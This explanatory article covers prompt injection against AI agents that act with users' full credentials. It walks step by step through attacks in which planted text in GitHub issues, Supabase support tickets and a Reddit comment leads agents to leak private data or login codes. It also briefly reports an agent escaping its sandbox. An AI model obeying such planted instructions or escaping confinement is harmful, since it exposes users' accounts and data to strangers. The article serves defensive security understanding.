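# Prompt injection and the danger of AI agents with full user credentials

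## Why agents can obey instructions planted by strangers

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code repository, to act for a user. Many agents use the user's own logins. Security researchers object to this because of prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows untrusted text in its input as if it were an instruction. A stranger who gets a few sentences in front of the agent may then be able to act with the user's access. People in the field disagree about how likely this is with current models and how much access agents should therefore have.

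Suppose a user wants an AI assistant to summarise new emails each morning and draft replies. The quickest way to set it up is to give it full credentials: a login, a session cookie (the small file by which a website recognises a browser that has already logged in) or a token that lets the agent do whatever its user can do. The agent can then read ten years of mail, send messages in the user's name, delete them and change the forwarding settings. The alternative is scoped access, which limits the agent to named data and actions. To summarise and draft, it needs permission to read the inbox and save drafts, but not to send or delete messages. The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program gets only the access its task requires.

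That advice is old and applies to all software, but it matters more for an email agent because anyone who knows the address can put text into the model's input by sending an email.

### How a planted instruction reaches the model

Ordinary software builds the model's input by joining pieces of text. For the email assistant, these are the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages the agent has fetched. The model processes all of it as one sequence and produces a continuation, which may include a tool call. A tool call is a line in a fixed format that makes the surrounding software take an action, such as sending a message. The software carries out the call with whatever credentials the agent holds.

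Suppose one of the fetched messages contains an instruction addressed to the assistant. The user did not write it and may never see it. But the model receives it in the same sequence as the user's request, in the same ordinary language, and may produce the corresponding tool call. The mail server receives a properly authenticated command from the user's account and executes it like any other. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in a page, email or file that the agent reads. An attacker can do this without access to the agent, by putting text where the agent will read it.

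The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and has catalogued cases of it since. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions written in plain language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source. In his example, an email asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outsider and then delete the originals. The attack uses permission to read, send and delete, and whoever holds the reset emails can take over the accounts they belong to. If the assistant could only read and save drafts, the same message might produce a misleading summary or a strange draft, which the user could throw away.

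Willison complains that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean typing a clever prompt into a chatbot to make it misbehave, which he calls jailbreaking and regards as a separate problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intention the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, usually to get harmful content out of the model, whereas in a prompt injection a third party works against the user, for instance by stealing files or sending unauthorised email. Willison thinks the confusion matters in practice because a developer who believes the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor will conclude that the problem belongs to the vendor, and will connect the agent to a customer's mailbox without considering the risk.

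### Why databases are easier to protect

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases. The two are similar, but David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post, that the comparison is dangerous. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, and he was writing for security professionals who assumed they could fix prompt injection the way they fix SQL injection.

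Many programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a search box directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types database commands instead of a search term can get the database to run them. Attackers have used this flaw for nearly thirty years to copy or alter entire databases. A program can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which it sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The command is fixed before the text is added, so the database treats the text only as a search term.

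A language model has no such blank. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all arrive as tokens in one sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but nothing inside the model enforces that.

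Developers can defend against prompt injection by scanning incoming text for likely attacks, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, or marking which parts of the input are data. David C says these defences all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one itself. He recommends some of them because they make attacks less likely to succeed, but he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix comparable to parameterised queries for SQL injection.

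David C suggests that an older category of security flaw, the confused deputy, is the better comparison. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a company's printing service might be able to open every file on the network. An employee who isn't allowed to read the payroll file could then get a copy by asking the service to print it. Engineers can fix the service by making it check, for each request, what the person asking is allowed to see. That fix depends on knowing who is asking, which a model reading a mixed sequence of tokens cannot reliably establish. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

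If a model only predicts the next token, nothing in that mechanism rules out a successful injection, so defenders have no guarantee. It doesn't follow that injections succeed often, because training changes which continuations are likely, and developers could in principle train a model until obeying an injected instruction becomes extremely rare. The failure rate therefore has to be measured.

Designers can plan for failure by considering the worst a successful injection could do. David C reasons that if an outsider's text can steer the agent's tool calls, the worst case is the same as if the attacker had those tools directly. For the email assistant with full credentials, the designer should imagine a stranger with direct access to the user's mailbox. If that is intolerable, the designer can use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do whatever the model produces, or not use a language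 model for the job. David C also cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, so an assistant handling a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

All of this advice assumes that some injections will get through. Vendors sell "guardrail" products, filters meant to detect attacks, and advertise that they catch about 95% of them. Willison answers that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade", because an attacker can try again.

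If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Filter stops 95% | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

If a filter blocks 95% of malicious emails, an attacker has about an even chance of getting at least one through by the fourteenth. Each tenfold cut in the filter's miss rate means the attacker must send roughly ten times as many emails for the same odds, which is cheap to do.

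Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's chances, however, because variations on one idea tend to fail together and some targets resist everything. VentureBeat reported on measurements published for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by about the eighth attempt. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

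If one in twenty assistants obeys a planted message, an attacker who sends one to ten thousand people will claim about five hundred victims on average, whether or not the attacks succeed independently of one another.

### The evidence that models now resist

The 95% argument dates from a time when injections worked routinely, and newer models are much harder to fool. One test used an email assistant much like the one above, running on Opus 4.6. Its prompt prohibited revealing credentials, running code from emails or sending data out. About 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from it failed. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that AI labs' training against injection is working, and said it matched his own experience. He still advised against any deployment in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will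 fail.

Stronger evidence came in the summer from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on the user's machine. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve risky steps. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead, and the system also scans what tools return for signs of planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, which the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, using the software available on July 17. The firm ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet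 5 in auto mode.

Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In Codex's Auto-review mode, which also checks actions automatically, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded. In its Full Access mode, 19.03% succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had updated Auto-review shortly before the article appeared, and that the test used a common browser connection without the protections in each company's own browser extension.

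With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If those were the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. Nearly all of the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, which left little for the reviewer model to catch. Anthropic's separate work with the safety firm Apollo Research better shows how well the reviewer itself performs. When Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, the reviewer at first missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were built to find the reviewer's weak points, so the miss rate in normal traffic should be lower.

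The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 720 trials. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are hardly independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. The limit applies only to attacks of the same kind and quality, and these attacks were at a disadvantage because they had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against Opus 5 or auto mode itself.

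Using attacks adapted to each defence, Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Nicholas Carlini, one of that paper's main authors, also contributed to Anthropic's article, so the company almost certainly knew about the problem. An attacker's skill matters as much as persistence. OpenAI found that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of indirect injection scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

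OpenAI's later tests found failure rates that were low but well above zero. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 3.77% of indirect ones. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. At a 2.87% failure rate, 24 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. These rates come from test environments full of deliberate attacks, so they do not measure the chance that a given user suffers a breach. The July result also can't be applied directly to the models people use in December, because Anthropic's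 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer Fable on November 9.

### The replies, and a prediction

An Anthropic employee joked on Twitter that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. Willison (2026) replied the day after the article was published. He agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. He said he would love to believe the injection result, but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack through a malicious software package and said he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He planned to keep working on ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

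Before the end of August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three of five, three of five and four of five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* presented this as another case of a model following what it reads. Willison (2026) also treated it as a prompt injection at first, but corrected himself when a reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. On that reading, Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the score of zero. It still counts against relying on auto mode to protect a machine full of credentials, because the user loses the same things whether or not the attack is a prompt injection. In its article, Anthropic does not claim to have eliminated the risk, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes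 to live systems themselves.

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted in January that the year would bring a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents. The phrase refers to the space shuttle lost in 1986 and to the idea, from an essay by Rehberger, that people grow used to unsafe practices because nothing has gone wrong yet. Willison said he was among those who run agents with almost unlimited access to their own computers. The worst version he imagined was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims publish. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack every six months and that it hasn't happened.

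In his August reply, Willison still treated the prediction as open and said he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. A serious incident had already occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison calls that cyberattack accidental and evidently did not count it as the disaster he had predicted. As of early December, the prediction remains open.

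## Simon Willison's three conditions for data theft

In June 2025 Willison argued that an attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Whoever sets up an agent decides what it can reach, so they can apply this test without relying on failure rates, which change with every new model.

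Private data is anything the agent can read and the attacker can't, such as a mailbox, a customer database or unpublished code. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model. External communication is any route by which the data can get back to the attacker, and Willison considers the possible routes "almost limitless". This condition is the easiest to overlook because an agent can pass on information without sending a message. To load an image from a website, a program sends the site a web address, which can contain a customer's name or a password that whoever runs the site can then read. A link can leak data in the same way when the user clicks it.

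Data theft requires all three conditions because the attacker has to get an instruction to the agent, have it read private data, and get that data out. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent that can't communicate externally may still look up a secret on the attacker's instruction, but the secret stays with the user. An email assistant that can read and send messages meets all three conditions with one tool, because strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private correspondence, and the assistant can send that correspondence to the attacker.

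Even when the conditions are met, theft succeeds only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily trick" such an agent, which was a fair description of mid-2025 models but is less accurate for current ones. He listed 17 cases of the problem, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

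A vendor can do that only for its own product. Many users now assemble agents themselves with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services through connectors called MCP servers. A user might add one server that reads company files and another that fetches web pages, and neither supplier will have checked what the two allow together.

Full credentials make this worse because every account they open adds to the private data an attacker can steal. A planted message can expose one mailbox if the email assistant has a token only for that mailbox. But if the assistant works in a browser where the user has also logged in to a bank and an employer's file store, the same message can expose data from those too. The stranger's text, the private data and the means of sending that data out can then be in different accounts. For coding agents, Willison advises supplying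 only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little from them.

### A stranger's issue on GitHub

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a data theft that two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs staged in May 2025. GitHub is a website where developers keep code in public or private repositories. On a public repository, anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, and anyone can read the pull requests, which developers use to propose changes. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent use the user's access to read issues and repositories and to open pull requests.

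The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. They filed an issue on the game that included a planted request for information about its author. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted request, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could read the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

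The attack did not require breaking into GitHub, because the agent used the owner's legitimate access to the private repositories. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server. The Claude desktop app asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his post on the case, Willison wrote that he had been worrying about people who combine several MCP servers, but here a single server met all three conditions.

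Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent only the repositories its task needs. It also sells a tool that can limit an agent to one repository per session. With that limit, an agent that reads the public issues can't open the private repositories. An agent working in a private repository could still come across planted text there, but its pull requests would stay private.

In August 2025, GitHub added a narrower protection that scans tool calls involving public repositories and blocks any secrets it finds (GitHub, 2025). This should stop an agent from publishing a password or an access token, but it probably would not have stopped this leak, because a salary and a project name don't look like credentials.

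### A support ticket at Supabase

Stolen data can also leave through a database entry. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from researchers at General Analysis involving Supabase, which provides databases for apps. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer then asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent connects to the database under a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see. It follows the planted instructions, reads a private table of access tokens for other services, and copies the tokens into the ticket's message thread, where the attacker can read them.

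Supabase already recommended limiting the agent to read-only access to one project. According to Supabase's current documentation, the read-only setting runs all queries as a database user without write permission and turns off the other tools that make changes. Without the project setting, the agent can reach every project in the organisation.

| Condition | Unrestricted agent | Read-only agent, one project |
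|---|---|---|
| Private data | All the organisation's projects | One project |
| Untrusted content | Support tickets | Support tickets |
| External communication | Can write to a ticket the attacker reads | None through the database |

The read-only setting breaks the attack because it removes external communication. Limiting the agent to one project reduces the private data it can reach, but the tokens may well be in the same project as the tickets. A good deal of risk remains even with both settings, because the agent still reads the attacker's ticket and can still read the tokens, and Cursor may give it other tools that reach the internet. Willison wrote of the "enormous risk involved even with a read-only MCP" and urged Supabase to warn its users more explicitly.

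*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase's reply that September, rejects part of the account. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way, and it denied that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, which it said the database still enforces. But it conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this scenario, so the attacker gets the same tokens either way. The company agreed with Willison about the remaining risk, calling prompt injection its "number one concern" even in read-only mode. It had tried attaching warnings to query results and using models to detect dangerous content, and found that both reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to live customer data.

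### Closing the way out

Willison proposes removing one of the three conditions entirely. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison agreed that models are unpredictable, but he rejected redundancy for the same reason he rejects filters.

Willison usually chooses to remove external communication. An assistant without private data can't do much for its user, and one that never reads text from strangers can't handle ordinary email or search the web. Blocking external communication limits the assistant less, and ordinary software can do it without relying on a model to detect suspicious requests.

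OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, works this way. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it for organisations in February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. In *Lockdown Mode*, Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good" because the restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

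According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, planted instructions can still arrive in a saved page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer even with the setting on. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't get out, since apps that remain enabled or a newly discovered technique might let it out. The setting also has no effect on network access in Codex. OpenAI warns organisations choosing which apps to allow that an app that can write is dangerous if an attacker might see what it writes, which also explains the Supabase case.

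Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode and the Deep Research feature, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and blocks many of the actions it could take in connected apps. Users can no longer have it book a trip or work through a set of websites. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, considers the loss worthwhile for people who are at higher risk because of who they are or the data they handle.

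In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison reports that researchers got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, through Anthropic's own servers, which were on the agent's list of allowed sites.

### Harm without theft

An attacker who plants an email telling an assistant to delete the inbox or pay a false invoice doesn't need a way to send data out. These attacks need only a stranger's text and permission to act, so an agent can pass Willison's test and still do serious damage. Willison acknowledges this gap and says some of the other risks are "even nastier" than theft.

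An older rule for browser software covers more kinds of harm. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, has a guideline called *The Rule Of 2*, which Willison (2025) dates to 2019. It allows code to have at most two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, being written in an unsafe programming language, and running with high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a mistake in the code that opens images can let a malicious image corrupt the computer's memory and take control of the program. The attacker can then do whatever the program could do, including deleting files. Developers can avoid this by using a safer language, running the code in a sandbox with few privileges, or accepting input only from a source they can verify. Chromium's engineers consider a program highly privileged if it can do anything its user can do, as an agent with full credentials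 can.

The comparison suggests a stricter rule for agents than Willison's. A developer can rewrite an image reader in a safe language, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a language model, which takes in instructions and data as one sequence. An agent therefore always has the equivalent of the unsafe language, so by Chromium's reasoning it could have untrusted input or high privilege, but not both.

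Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on both Chromium's rule and the lethal trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, run in a test environment without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has approved the draft.

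Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule "a lot" because the addition of state changes covered the harms that his own framework missed. He thought it was the best practical advice available for building agents. On reflection, he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state as "safe", when it can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them can change only things of little consequence, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

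Under Ayzenberg's reading, the rule covers deletion and payments. A user's mailbox and bank account are sensitive systems, so an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete mail or move money has all three properties and needs supervision. This coverage depends on the developer correctly judging which systems are sensitive. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misleading answers.

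The supervision may be the weakest part. Meta warns that a user might blindly confirm a warning. Willison quotes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could take over the approvals, partly because people want agents that run in the background, when no one is there to approve actions.

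## What Brave found in browsers that act with a user's logins

People stay logged in to dozens of sites in one browser, so an agent that operates the browser can start with full credentials for all of them. Several companies released these "agentic browsers" in 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas. The user types a request in a side panel, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks and fills in forms. That year, engineers at Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, showed that text on a web page could make these agents misuse their users' accounts.

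### What normally keeps websites apart

After a user logs in to a site, the browser sends the site's session cookie with every later request to it, and the site treats any request carrying that cookie as the user's own. This would be dangerous if one website could use another's session. A user might have a bank open in one tab and a stranger's page in another, and the stranger's page can run scripts, small programs that the browser executes. Since 1995, browsers have kept the two apart with the same-origin policy, which lets a script read a page only if that page has the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number as the script's own. The policy also applies when the stranger's page embeds the bank's page in a frame. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to attack,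 whereas people can now safely visit almost any site.

The same-origin policy does not restrict the user, who may copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it anywhere. An agent can do this without being asked. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the agent keeps what it has read in its interaction history and can type it into the next page. The browser does not block this because no script has read another site's page. The security firm Trail of Bits, which audited several agentic browsers, reports in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that these browsers automatically attach the user's cookies to the agent's requests. Planted text that the agent obeys therefore works like a script that can use every site where the user is logged in.

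### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib, describes the attack on Comet that Brave published on August 20, 2025. Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, did the research, and Sahib is the company's vice president for privacy and security.

The attack began with a Reddit comment that contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. A Comet user opened the post and clicked a button to summarise the page. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's request, and the agent followed the comment's instructions without any further action from the user.

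| What the agent did | Access it used | Did a summary need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the post and its comments | Text of the open page | Yes |
| Opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address | The user's Perplexity login | No |
| Had Perplexity email a one-time login code to that address | Permission to open pages and submit forms | No |
| Opened Gmail and read the code | The user's Gmail login | No |
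| Posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment | The user's Reddit login and permission to post | No |

The attacker could then read the reply and take over the victim's Perplexity account. Emailing a one-time code protects an account only if nobody but its owner can open the mailbox, and here the agent could open it too. The same-origin policy would have stopped an ordinary script on the Reddit page from reading the Perplexity account page or the Gmail inbox.

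A summary needed only the first kind of access. Chaikin and Sahib make the same point when they ask whether a browser needs to open a user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on July 27 and released a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On August 11 Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish, and on August 13 its final test before publication suggested that the fix worked. After publishing on August 20, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it a second time.

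Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to fix it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both companies could be right if Perplexity meant the demonstrated attack and Brave meant variations on it.

Perplexity had also looked for such flaws in Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test in which planted text made the agent collect the user's emails from Gmail and send them to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Brave still got a login code out of Gmail, which suggests that blocking the known attacks did little to protect an agent that could open the mailbox.

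### Is the problem systemic?

Brave published more cases in October. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet could pick up instructions from a screenshot containing text too faint for the user to notice. In another browser, Fellou, the instructions could be visible on the page, and the user only had to ask the agent to open it. At the end of the month, Chaikin and Sahib described in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* how hidden text made Opera's agent copy the user's email address from their Opera account page and send it to an attacker.

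Opera overlooked Brave's report for six days, then fixed the flaw within hours of finding the report. It rated the risk as low, partly because its staff could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time. Brave's timeline records no fix for the Comet screenshot flaw or for Fellou, and Willison wrote that he couldn't tell whether either company had dealt with them.

Brave called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". The October cases support this because in all three companies' products, untrusted text reached a model that could act with the user's logins. The instructions took different forms, so a filter for hidden text would have missed the visible text in Fellou. But Brave chose to publish these demonstrations because they worked, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. Brave did not report that anyone had lost data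 or money to them. Opera's 10% is the only success rate reported for any of these attacks, and it comes from the company that had the flaw.

Brave also competes with Perplexity, Fellou and Opera, and it announced in its first post that it was developing a similar feature. This may affect how Brave describes the danger, but others have supported its basic findings. Opera reproduced the attack on its browser, Perplexity acknowledged the first flaw in Comet, and academic researchers found the same weakness.

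Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026, with some funding from Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among them. In four of the products (Atlas in its agent mode, Comet, Claude for Chrome, and Chrome with Google's Gemini), the agent could read a page from another site embedded in the page the user was viewing. The researchers staged a complete data theft on Atlas, but for the other three they established only that a theft was possible if an injection succeeded. OpenAI declined the report, saying it didn't include a full end-to-end injection attack.

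Wang and colleagues did measure success rates, in a test where the agent first handled private information for the user on one site and then encountered planted text on another. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, wrote the private information into the second site in 99 of 150 runs. The pages were synthetic, every run included an attack, and the agent already had the information in its history, so this rate does not measure the risk of ordinary browsing. The model was also older than those in the July test, in which Claude Code resisted every injection.

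*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six AI browsers and plugins it tested to copy a user's login credentials and send them to an attacker.

Brave published two more cases that month, in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*. One involved Tabstack, a Mozilla service that agents use to access the web. When Brave asked it to summarise a page, the agent instead sent the conversation to a form on an attacker's site. Mozilla confirmed the flaw within a day and had fixed it by June 1. The other involved Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the user's next words. Text planted in a document could make it suggest the user's credentials. Brave considers this less serious because Cotypist's suggestions take effect only when the user presses a key.

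### What Brave built instead

Brave proposed that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from a page's contents when sending both to the model. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, replied "If only it were that easy!", because nobody had shown a convincing way to make a model respect the separation. He agreed that Comet had many security holes, but he noted that Brave was developing a similar feature and strongly expected that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

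His technical objection applies to only one of Brave's proposals. Chaikin and Sahib had warned that a model's output may be unsafe once the model has read a page, no matter how the browser labels the text. They also proposed isolating the agent from the user's regular browsing, which works even if the model can't recognise a planted instruction.

Brave based its own feature, AI browsing, on isolation and released it in its Nightly test version in December 2025, as Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported. The agent works in a new browser profile with separate cookies and site data, so it starts with none of the user's existing logins. Users have to enable the feature on a page of experimental settings and then start it deliberately. By May 5, 2026, Brave had extended it to all release channels, still as an opt-in test.

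A second model, the "alignment checker", compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's request. If the two don't match, Brave warns the user and asks for permission. The checker doesn't receive the page's raw text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. Brave acknowledges that planted text could still lead the first model to produce output that the checker wrongly approves.

If an agent read the same Reddit comment in a fresh Brave profile, it would not be logged in to the user's accounts, so it could not open their Perplexity account, read their Gmail or post from their Reddit account. The attack would fail even if the agent obeyed every instruction and the checker missed the attack. The agent could still give a false summary or leak something the user had typed into the conversation.

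A separate profile works well for the tasks Brave suggests, such as comparing products across shops or summarising the news, because they don't require an account. It is much less convenient for answering email or changing an existing booking, since the user has to log in again inside the agent's profile. Trail of Bits recommends the same kind of isolation, but concedes that it removes much of these browsers' appeal.

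### Chrome's limits on which sites an agent can reach

Google lets its agent keep the user's logins and tries to limit where it can use them. Chrome's auto browse feature, launched on January 28, 2026, can work with websites the user is already logged in to, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planned gating function that decides which origins are relevant to each task and whether the agent may only read them or also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed only to read the recipe site but also to fill a cart at the grocer's.

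A separate model also checks each proposed action, using a description of the action instead of the page's text. Chrome asks the user for permission before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The agent also tries to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

Chrome should block the Comet attack too, because summarising a Reddit post doesn't require Gmail or a Perplexity account. Unlike Brave's profile, Chrome's defence depends on correctly identifying which sites are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how Chrome decides this or how well the decision withstands malicious input. Part of the answer, according to Parker, is that the gating function is never exposed to untrusted web content. But the main model is exposed to it, and that model proposes the sites that the gating function considers.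 Tasks become harder when the gate wrongly rejects a site, and Parker expects to keep adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions.

Google also began with a simpler version that doesn't separate read-only sites from the rest, so the agent can act on any site that the gate lets it read. In the Reddit example, only the second model and the request for permission would then be left to prevent the public reply. Under the full design, Chrome would also keep the agent from seeing embedded pages that come from unrelated sites, but in the University of Washington tests, Gemini in Chrome could read embedded pages from other sites.

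Brave's design offers stronger protection for existing accounts if the user never logs in inside the agent's profile, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. That advantage shrinks with each login the user adds. If the user signs in to both Gmail and Reddit there, the agent can carry data from one to the other, as Comet's agent did. Brave relies on its models to notice this misuse. It doesn't ask for permission site by site because it believes frequent prompts teach people to ignore warnings. Chrome would still check whether each site was relevant to the task, so it may be safer for someone who wants an agent to use many accounts.

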